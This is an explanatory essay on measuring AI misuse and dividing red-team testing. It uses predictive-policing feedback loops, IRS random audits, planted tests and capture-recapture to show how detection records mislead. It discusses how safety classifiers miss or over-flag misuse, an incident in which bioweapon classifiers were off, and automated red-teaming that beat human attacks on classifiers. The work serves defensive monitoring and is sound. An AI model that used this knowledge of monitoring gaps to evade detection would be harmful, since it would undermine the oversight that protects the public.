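AI laws have no counterpart to the rule that at least two of a bank's three scenarios must come from intelligence. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and to track and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to monitor their models after release and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

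The Code comes closest to requiring that incidents shape tests. Signatories must consider monitoring results and serious incidents when they identify risks. They must also use background information, which can include data on past incidents, to inform their model evaluations. The Code does not set a number or share of tests that must come from real cases. A company could meet the duty to use background information with a careful review of its misuse records or with a brief literature search.

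California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting. Neither law requires a company to change its red-team tests after an incident.

California's definition of a critical incident also leaves out most of what misuse telemetry contains. It covers events such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or a death after someone steals a model. An account that a company bans for writing malware would normally fall well short of that, so Anthropic could have kept its records of nearly all the 832 accounts in its study private.

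## Feedback loops when effort follows past detections

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen next, so that police can send patrols there. The patrols find crimes and add them to the records, which then shape the next forecast. Researchers have studied this loop with simulations, field data and a mathematical proof.

### Drug crime in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compares two maps of drug crime in Oakland, California. The first shows drug crimes in police records from 2010. The second shows estimates of how many people in each area used illegal drugs, based on a 2011 national health survey and a synthetic population (simulated residents with the same make-up as the real city).

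Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland after accounting for population density, but drug arrests were clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside the clusters.

Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm borrows from earthquake models, in which one shock makes aftershocks more likely, so a recent crime raises the predicted risk of crime in that part of the city. It uses the type, place and time of past crimes and no data on race. In a simulation of 2011, it would still have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

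So far the simulation had no feedback, because patrols added nothing to the records. In a second version, Lum and Isaac increased the recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and used the larger numbers in later forecasts. The gap between forecasts for targeted and untargeted areas then grew wider than it had without the extra crimes.

The 20% was an assumption, so the study can't show how much extra crime real patrols find. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions. PredPol objected that it doesn't forecast drug crime, though *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) quotes an email in which the company's lobbyist listed drug crime among the things it predicts. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offer an estimate of drug use that doesn't come from the police. They add, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and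 Bias*, that the loop would occur even if their estimates of drug use were wrong, because extra discoveries in targeted areas would distort a record that was perfectly representative to begin with.

### Ten per cent against nine

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of coloured balls. One patrol goes out each day to one of two districts. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball for one in district B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. Crimes in the district without a patrol add no balls.

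Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of its visits to A and 9% of its visits to B. If patrols matched the true crime rates, A would get 10 out of every 19, or 52.6%. Let *x* be A's current share of the balls, which is also its chance of getting the patrol. The chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is

0.10*x* / (0.10*x* + 0.09(1 − *x*))

| A's share of patrols | Chance that the next recorded crime is in A |
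|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0% |
| 50% | 52.6% |
| 90% | 90.9% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

The chance that a new record comes from district A is always a little higher than A's current share of patrols, so new records tend to push that share up until A has every patrol. Ensign and colleagues proved that the district with the higher crime rate ends up with all the patrols, however small the difference and whichever district had more records at the start. When patrols are split evenly, the new records correctly reflect the difference in crime rates. Moving patrols to match those records introduces the error, because A then gets more records both from its higher crime rate and from its extra patrols.

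Reaching that point can take a very long time, however. With discovery rates of 10% in A and 9% in B, each doubling of B's records raises the ratio of A's records to B's by only about 8%. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, it would typically take hundreds of billions of recorded crimes for A to reach a 90% share. If patrols find crime twice as often in A as in B, it takes about 9,000. The loop is therefore most worrying when discovery rates differ widely. It also runs faster when the software discards old records, because the earlier, more even split no longer holds down A's share.

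When the two rates are equal, the formula reduces to *x*, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall, and early luck decides the split. In an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the urn starts with 30 red balls and 10 black ones because the police used to favour A, A's long-run share will average 75%, and the police won't learn from more patrols that the districts have equal rates.

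### Counting discoveries less where patrols are frequent

Ensign and colleagues correct for the feedback loop by discarding some of the discoveries. When a patrol finds a crime, they draw a second ball and record the crime only if that ball is the other colour. If A gets 90% of patrols, a crime found in A has a 10% chance of being recorded, while a crime found in B has a 90% chance.

For example, if 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and find 90 crimes, and the other 100 go to B and find 9, A appears to have ten times as much crime as B. The correction leaves an average of 9 crimes from A and 8.1 from B, which is the true ratio of 10 to 9.

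This works for any split of patrols. The chance that a day adds a record from each district is:

A: *x* × 0.10 × (1 − *x*)

B: (1 − *x*) × 0.09 × *x*

Both lines contain *x*(1 − *x*), which cancels when one is divided by the other, so new records arrive in a ratio of 10 to 9 whatever the current split. A's share settles at 52.6%.

A police force can instead keep all its data and divide each district's discoveries by that district's share of patrols. That gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 9/0.1 = 90 for B. Neither method helps with a district that gets no patrols, because it has no records to adjust.

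Ensign and colleagues tried the correction on the Oakland data. Police records showed 609 past incidents in one area and 7 in another, but estimated daily drug use was only about one and a half times as high in the first, so it should have received 61% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn gave it all of them, while the corrected urn settled near the right share. When the team applied the same filter to the records that went into PredPol's algorithm, its forecasts were still noisy but varied around the right split.

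### Reports from the public

Police also learn about crimes from public calls, which can come from districts without a patrol. In the urn model, these reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. The table uses the same two districts and assumes that the public reports crime at the true rate in both.

| Weight given to public reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
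| 10% | 63.6% |
| 50% | 53.9% |
| 100% | 52.6% |

Even a small weight on public reports helps a lot here, because the rates are close. If patrols instead found crime twice as often in A as in B, A should get 67% of patrols, but with a 10% weight on public reports it would still get 91%.

Real reports are biased too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá and removed the share that victims in each district don't report. Software trained on the rest predicted too few hotspots in districts where people rarely called the police. Reports also aren't fully independent of patrols. Isaac cites a study of American cities by Levitt, in which a 10% increase in officers per person was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate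 for household thefts.

A field trial of predictive policing software in Los Angeles gave a more reassuring result. The software used records of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims. Each day, officers were randomly assigned a patrol map made by either the software or a human analyst. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference between the two in the racial make-up of arrests. Arrests were about twice as common in the areas on the software's maps, but crime was also high enough there that arrests per crime did not rise.

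The trial is good evidence that this software didn't immediately make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. But it is weak evidence about feedback, because it lasted five to eight months in each police division and didn't measure whether patrols became more concentrated over time. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for software that relies on arrests, or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

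Even simple methods can create a feedback loop. When Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, they found feedback both with PredPol's algorithm and with simple maps of recent crime. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods. A manager who ranks kinds of misuse in a spreadsheet could also create a loop, and which kinds got extra attention would depend on which records happened to come first.

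### How the loop could close at an AI company

A patrol that finds a crime adds it to the crime figures. A red-team test that finds a weakness doesn't add a case of misuse, so a loop at an AI company needs more links:

1. Tests for one kind of misuse lead to better detectors for it.
2. The new detectors catch more of that misuse.
3. The higher counts lead the company to test for it again.

**The first link, from red-teaming to new detectors, is documented.** Staff from the US National Nuclear Security Administration red-teamed Claude for a year, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs based on what they learned. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and ran it on part of Claude's live traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives another example. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the company found that the tool could help people send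 spam, so it developed new ways to detect this. Misuse records can also lead to detectors. Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic had expanded its classifiers after the study of 832 accounts.

**The second link is only partly documented.** The nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in a test with artificial conversations, and Anthropic reports that it also caught concerning content in live traffic. Anthropic hasn't published how many nuclear cases it recorded before and after it began using the classifier, so a rise in the count is likely but unconfirmed.

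Anthropic's example of a correct detection by its nuclear misuse classifier came from its own red team. Testers who didn't know about the classifier sent Claude deliberately alarming prompts, and the classifier flagged them. A company that doesn't remove such prompts from its records would count its own tests as misuse. The classifier also flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second tool cleared after reviewing them together. Without that second check, a week of heavy news about the region could look like a surge in nuclear misuse.

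**The third link is mostly inferred.** OpenAI builds a set of tests called Production Benchmarks from difficult conversations in its production data, including some that its existing models handled poorly. Records of real use therefore shape its tests, but OpenAI chooses these conversations for their difficulty rather than giving more tests to whatever has the highest count. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also lists a separate evaluation with representative prompts. Google DeepMind's cyber tests are a closer match because the team used prevalence as one of three criteria for choosing attacks, but that was a single round of tests.

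An invented example shows what could happen if all three links held. Suppose fraud and hacking each have 10,000 attempts a year, and the company detects 11% of the fraud and 10% of the hacking. Each year, it red-teams whichever has more recorded cases, and the resulting detectors raise the detection rate for that type of misuse by 10 percentage points.

| Year | Recorded fraud | Recorded hacking |
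|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3,100 | 1,000 |

By the third year, fraud appears to have almost tripled and to be three times as common as hacking, even though the number of attempts never changed. This distortion arises because the company gave all the work to the category with the highest count. If it had divided the work in proportion to the counts, and each unit of work had improved detection equally, recorded fraud would have stayed 10% above recorded hacking.

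The loop may be weaker than in policing. A patrol in one district can't watch another, but a company can add a fraud classifier and keep its hacking classifier running. Investigators' time is more limited, though, because hours spent on fraud can't go to hacking. Detection also can't exceed 100%, so growth in recorded fraud from better detection must eventually stop. And tests may lead to fixes that make the model refuse more fraud requests, or to bans that drive fraudsters away. Recorded fraud could then fall, and the company would move its tests elsewhere.

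### Breaking the loop

Like calls from the public, outside tips can reveal misuse that the company wasn't looking for. Anthropic compares its data with industry reports and other outside sources, and monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. But the group that exposed the Bangui operation studies Wagner, so it is unlikely to report a dating scam. If a company asks its partners to look for more of what it has already found, their tips become part of the feedback loop.

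A company can also label each case with the detector that found it, and leave out cases from newly strengthened detectors when it uses counts to set test priorities. In the fraud example, the original detectors would still have found 1,100 cases of fraud and 1,000 of hacking in the third year. The company would have to keep the old versions running for comparison. Attackers may also learn to avoid the old versions, so misuse could grow while the count stays steady. Cases found by the new detectors are still useful for designing tests.

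For human investigations, the urn correction suggests dividing the number of cases found by the hours spent looking. Suppose investigators find 9 influence operations in 900 hours and 2 fraud cases in 100 hours. They found more influence operations, but the fraud work produced twice as many cases per hour. That rate may fall with more work, because the first hours of any search tend to turn up the easiest cases. Moving another 100 hours to fraud would show whether the rate holds.

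Searches that don't start from a known kind of misuse also help, and the simplest is to review a random sample of traffic. Anthropic's *Clio* describes a tool that finds patterns across large numbers of conversations. The tool revealed coordinated misuse that no single conversation would have shown, including a network of automated accounts that Anthropic banned. It also showed where existing classifiers flagged too much or too little. But people still have to decide which patterns look suspicious, and investigators who have spent a year on fraud will probably recognise fraud first.

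## Estimating what the record misses and dividing a test budget

Tax authorities also need to know how much wrongdoing their records miss. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs operational audits on returns that look suspicious, to collect unpaid tax. It also runs research audits on a random sample of returns, to estimate how much tax people fail to pay overall.

### Audits chosen at random

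The IRS sets each tax return's chance of selection for a random audit, so it knows how far to scale up what the auditors find. If a return had a 50% chance of selection and the auditor finds $1,000 of unpaid tax, the IRS counts it as $2,000. If the chance was 1%, the same $1,000 counts as $100,000. An AI company does the same when it divides recorded cases of misuse by the probability of detection, but it has to estimate that probability because the records don't contain it.

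Random audits are expensive and many find nothing. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) studied whether the same audits could both collect money and measure underpayment. Working with the IRS, they used its random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for all taxpayers. Each year a program received more than 10,000 returns, with 500 details about each, and picked 600 to audit. It got the results a year later and estimated the average underpayment across all the returns. The team ran each strategy 20 times, using a different 80% of the data each time.

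| How the program chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, about 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

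Bias here means the difference between the average of the 20 runs and the true value. Adaptive bin sampling groups tax returns by predicted underpayment and samples more heavily from the groups with high predictions, but still gives returns in the low groups a known chance of selection.

Choosing only the most suspicious tax returns found the most money but gave the most biased estimate. Making about 10% of the selections at random cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1% and gave up only 5% of the money. Adaptive bin sampling nearly removed the bias, but its estimates varied so much that its typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 25%, compared with 10% for the strategy with a small random share.

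Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method, because public agencies need estimates that aren't too high or too low year after year. A company that only needs to decide what to test next could reasonably choose the method with the smaller total error. Its error might be larger than 10%, though, because that figure depends on a model that learns from hundreds of new audit results a year. The simulation probably also overstates how well the strategy with no random audits works, because its 600 audits covered up to 6% of the returns. Henderson and colleagues warn that this strategy might not explore enough in a larger population.

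Auditors can miss problems even in randomly selected cases. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) explains how the IRS corrects for this. The IRS compares examiners with one another and estimates what the best one would have found in every audit. This raises the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. The correction doesn't account for tricks that every examiner misses. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as the usual examiners and generally identified different problems. A company could copy the pilot by giving the same random sample of conversations to two teams with different expertise.

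Measurement is also easy to cut, because it brings in little money. The research programme audited about 45,000 returns for 2001 but only 4,000 for 2021, 2,500 of which it chose because they seemed likely to yield a large tax change. The IRS still bases its projections for tax year 2022 largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. Staff cuts make the programme harder to rebuild. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the agency's examination and collection workforce fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026.

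### Random samples of AI conversations

An AI company can sample conversations the way the IRS samples tax returns. Anthropic's tool Clio has a model read each conversation in a sample and answer a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio then groups similar answers and writes a description of each group.

Anthropic used a random sample of conversations to look for gaps in its classifiers. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, and the team compared the ratings for each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (r = 0.71), but the exceptions were more useful for finding gaps. According to *Clio*, the classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive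 themes. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

The 31% is close to a detection probability, but some conversations in that group may not have broken a rule. The comparison also relies on the model's ratings being correct, so it would not reveal misuse that both the model and the classifiers missed.

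Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Some of their results included rule-breaking, although none of the groups set out to measure misuse. Anthropic shared most of these results but withheld those that described how users got round its safeguards.

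Outsiders can't turn these results into rates of misuse. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the tool tends to favor the worst interpretation and can make ordinary conversations sound harmful. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a problem in every one. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories, including "nothing notable".

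Rare harms are a bigger problem. If one conversation in a million involves a certain harm, a random sample of 250,000 has a 78% chance of containing none. At Clio's 2024 cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, reading 10 million would cost only about $4,900 and turn up 10 real cases on average. But if the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, those 10 cases would be mixed in with about 10,000 false alarms.

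*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used lists of words and phrases to find users who abused a chatbot. Its hate-speech list flagged about one message in 10,000, but only 1.3% of the flags that the researchers checked were correct. That implies one or two correct flags per million messages, and the researchers excluded the category from their interpretation.

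A company can improve its chances of finding misuse by sampling some traffic more heavily, as the IRS does with high-risk returns. It might read one in 10 biology conversations and one in 10,000 of the rest, then count each biology case it finds as 10 and each other case as 10,000. The biology estimate would be fairly steady, but a single case elsewhere would add 10,000 to the total, so the company should investigate that case before using it to estimate how common misuse is.

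Privacy rules remove some of the rare cases in a sample. Anthropic Insights drops any group with too few users or conversations, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. The minimum protects people with unusual but innocent conversations but also hides a lone attacker. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes a way to extract private information from summaries like Clio's, although a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks on the pilot's data and couldn't identify any users. *Urania* (2025) offers a mathematical privacy guarantee by releasing only keywords that several conversations share, which would make a lone attacker even harder to see.

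Anthropic's safety staff can search without the minimum group size and can trace results to accounts. Their searches include some traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude, which the outside groups couldn't study. Neither the staff nor the outside groups can see traffic from trusted organisations with zero data retention.

Researchers can also estimate hidden behaviour with a list experiment, in which each person sees several statements and reports only how many are true, so nobody has to admit to the behaviour individually. Some people's lists include an extra, sensitive statement. If those lists average 0.2 more true statements than the others, about 20% of people have done the sensitive thing. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared this method with direct questions among 2,500 people who do paid online research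 tasks, to learn how many had used AI for them. The method could help estimate misuse by ordinary people, such as students who make fake nude images of classmates, but not by ransomware gangs, which won't answer a survey.

### Planted tests

When misuse is too rare to sample, a company can send planted tests through its normal service and count how many its monitoring catches. In the invented example from the start, the record holds 5,000 cases of category A and 400 of category B. Suppose testers send 200 planted tests of each kind, and the monitoring catches 100 of the A tests and 4 of the B tests.

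| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 5,000 | 400 |
| Planted tests caught | 100 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Estimated detection probability | 50% | 2% |
| 95% interval for that probability | 43% to 57% | 0.55% to 5.0% |
| Estimated attempts | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Resulting interval for attempts | 8,800 to 11,700 | 7,900 to 73,000 |

The intervals account for chance in how many planted tests the company caught. A's is narrow. The upper end of B's is nine times the lower end because the company caught only four of B's tests. B's interval also contains all of A's, so the tests don't establish which category is more common, though they are some evidence that it is B. If B had only 10,000 attempts, its detection probability would be 4%, and the company would catch four or fewer of 200 tests only about one time in ten.

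More tests would narrow the interval. With 1,000 tests of B and 20 catches, the estimate would still be 20,000 attempts, but the interval would run from 13,000 to 33,000, entirely above A's.

If the company instead catches none of the 200, the detection probability is probably below 1.5%, since a higher one would have produced at least one catch more than 95% of the time. Four hundred real cases on record would then imply at least 27,000 attempts, with no upper limit. If the company had no real cases on record either, it would know very little about the number of attempts, because even at a detection probability of 1.5%, 100 attempts would all go undetected 22% of the time.

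The method's main limit is that testers can plant only what they can imagine. They will probably imitate the attackers in the record, who are the careless ones. In the earlier example, B's attempts came from careless people, whom the company catches 15% of the time, and careful people, whom it catches about once in 180 attempts. If testers copied only the careless people, the company would catch 30 of their 200 tests. They would then estimate 400 / 0.15, or about 2,700 attempts, instead of the true 20,000, and would confidently rank B below A.

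Testers could plant both careless and careful attempts and correct the count for each separately. The 300 careless cases would give an estimate of 2,000 attempts, and the 100 careful ones 18,000. But this works only if investigators can tell the two kinds apart in the record, and it leaves out any method that no tester has thought of.

Planted tests can also reveal a detector that isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers give feedback on its models. The setting that disabled them also turned off logging, so about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people left no alerts to review.

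Anthropic later had a model scan the transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The red teamers had in effect been sending planted tests for months, and the first day's results would have exposed the gap if someone had checked whether their prompts triggered an alert. Anthropic now believes there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

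No AI company seems to have published the share of planted misuse that its live monitoring catches, so outsiders can't use that share to correct any company's published counts.

### Attackers who appear on two lists

Two companies can estimate how many attackers they have both missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one company detects 120 actors, another detects 80, and 24 appear on both lists. The first company has found 24 of the second's 80, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all actors, the total is 120 / 0.3 = 400, or in one step:

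120 × 80 / 24 = 400

Together the companies have found 176 different actors out of an estimated 400, so they have missed about 224. Chance alone makes the total uncertain, with a range of roughly 300 to 530. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many patients a disease registry has missed.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an actor's chance of being on the other. Shared intelligence breaks this assumption. Anthropic passes intelligence to industry partners where it considers this appropriate, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the operation in Kenya. Suppose 12 of the 24 actors on both lists are on the second only because the first company sent a tip. Without them, the second company would have 68 actors and an overlap of 12, and the estimate would be 120 × 68 / 12 = 680. The original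 estimate was too low because the tips increased the overlap.

Actors who use only one provider have the opposite effect. Suppose 100 actors use only the first company's model, 100 use only the second's, and 100 use both. The first company detects 60% of the actors on its service, and the second detects 40%. Their lists contain 120 and 80 actors, with 24 in common, as before, but the true total is 300 instead of 400. The two biases could cancel, but it isn't safe to assume they do.

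Careless attackers also make the estimate too low, because both companies tend to catch them. False alarms raise it, because a customer whom one company bans by mistake will rarely be on the other's list. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Missed matches also raise the estimate, for example when one group uses different names and payment details with each company.

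Statisticians have partial remedies. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) presents a model for cases in which appearing on one list affects a person's chance of appearing on another, and some people are easier to find than others. It notes that researchers have used related methods to estimate the number of trafficking victims, who are also hidden and recorded separately by several organisations. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) deals with errors in registry diagnoses, which are similar to mistaken bans.

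There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of this kind for AI misuse. A single company could make a rough one from its own data. Anthropic used automated safeguards and investigators to find the 832 accounts in its cyber study, but did not report how many accounts each found or how many were found by both. Investigators often follow up automated alerts, so a fair comparison would credit them only with the accounts they found without an alert.

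### Dividing 100 days of testing

Once a company has even rough estimates of attempts, it can rank its red-team tests by how much harm a day of testing would prevent:

harm prevented per day = attempts × severity × chance that safeguards fail × improvement per day

Severity is the harm the model's help adds when an attempt succeeds. The chance that safeguards fail is the share of realistic attempts that get useful help. Improvement per day is the share of those failures that one day of testing and the resulting repairs remove.

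A company can estimate the chance of failure from earlier red-team results, but it needs the share of tests that failed, not just the number. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) notes that a company may find more harmful outputs simply because it has tested more. The company can estimate the improvement per day from past repairs, though this can change quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human attack on its biology classifiers in all 24 comparisons. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests took weeks to months. Finding flaws faster prevents more harm per day only if engineers can also repair them faster.

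All the numbers in this example budget are invented. Category C is a rare but very damaging kind of misuse, and the company catches about a fifth of it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 5,000 | 400 | 20 |
| Estimated attempts | 10,000 | 20,000 | 100 |
| Added harm per success | $500 | $300 | $600,000 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Improvement per day | 5% | 5% | 2% |
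| Harm prevented by the first day | $50,000 | $90,000 | $120,000 |

The company has 100 days for testing and sets aside 20 for harms with no recorded cases. It assigns the other 80 one at a time, each to the category where it would prevent the most harm. Each day removes a percentage of the failures that remain in a category, so later days there prevent less, and C shouldn't get all 80. C gets 57 days, B gets 17 and A gets 6, which prevents about $5.4 million of harm. Dividing the 80 days in proportion to recorded cases would give A 74 days, B 6 and C none, and would prevent about $1.5 million.

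The plan depends on the estimate of 20,000 attempts for B, which the planted tests left very uncertain. Here is what happens when only that number changes:

| Attempts in B | B's first day prevents | Ranking | Days for A | Days for B | Days for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,900 | $36,000 | C, A, B | 10 | 3 | 67 |
| 20,000 | $90,000 | C, B, A | 6 | 17 | 57 |
| 73,000 | $330,000 | B, C, A | 0 | 37 | 43 |

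B could rank anywhere from last to first within the range consistent with the results of 200 planted tests. C gets at least 43 days in every row, so the company can start work on C while it learns more about B.

Overestimating the number of attempts costs the company less than underestimating it. If it plans for 20,000 attempts and the true number is 7,900, it prevents $4.8 million of harm instead of a possible $5.0 million. If the true number is 73,000, it prevents $8.2 million instead of a possible $9.1 million. So it should lean towards B unless it has reason to think the low figure is more likely.

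It could also run 800 more planted tests of B. The last day of red-teaming in each category prevents about $39,000 of harm, so if the extra tests took five days of red-team time, roughly $200,000 of harm would go unprevented. The tests would be worthwhile if B turned out to be near the top of its range, but not if it was near the bottom, where the better plan prevents less than $200,000 of additional harm.

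Uncertainty about severity could change the ranking just as much. If C's harm per success were $60,000 instead of $600,000, the first day of testing it would prevent only $12,000 in harm, and C would rank last. The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, but the attackers in the two-route game switched to whichever route the company tested less. A therefore deserves a few days of testing even in the bottom row.

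Harms with no recorded cases need a separate reserve. If the company enters zero attempts for such a harm, the formula gives it a score of zero and no tests, however severe it is, and the company may never learn that the zero was wrong. Entering a guess doesn't help much when the plausible values differ by a factor of a thousand. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the range spans more than a factor of 100. B's range spans a factor of nine, so B belongs in the ranking, while an engineered pandemic belongs in the reserve.

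No established figure exists for the size of the reserve. The IRS put 37.5% of its 2021 research audits into the sample that represents all taxpayers, and in the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, a random share of about 10% provided most of the benefit. The 20 days reserved here are a share between those two, but audits that measure a known problem are only loosely comparable to tests that look for an unknown one. A company whose new model can do much more than its last one should reserve more, because its records describe the old model.

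The company might spend 12 of the 20 days on severe harms that the new model could make possible. It could give the other 8 to testers who have not read the misuse records, since people who know the past cases tend to invent variations on them. These testers would choose their own targets, and could also check which of the twelve kinds of deployed system in Kumar and colleagues' registry, such as coding agents and web-browsing agents, the company has not tested yet. When a tester gets dangerous help from the model, the company can build a detector for that harm and use planted tests to measure how often the detector catches it. This gives the company a rough range for the number of attempts, so it can move that harm into the ranked part of the budget.
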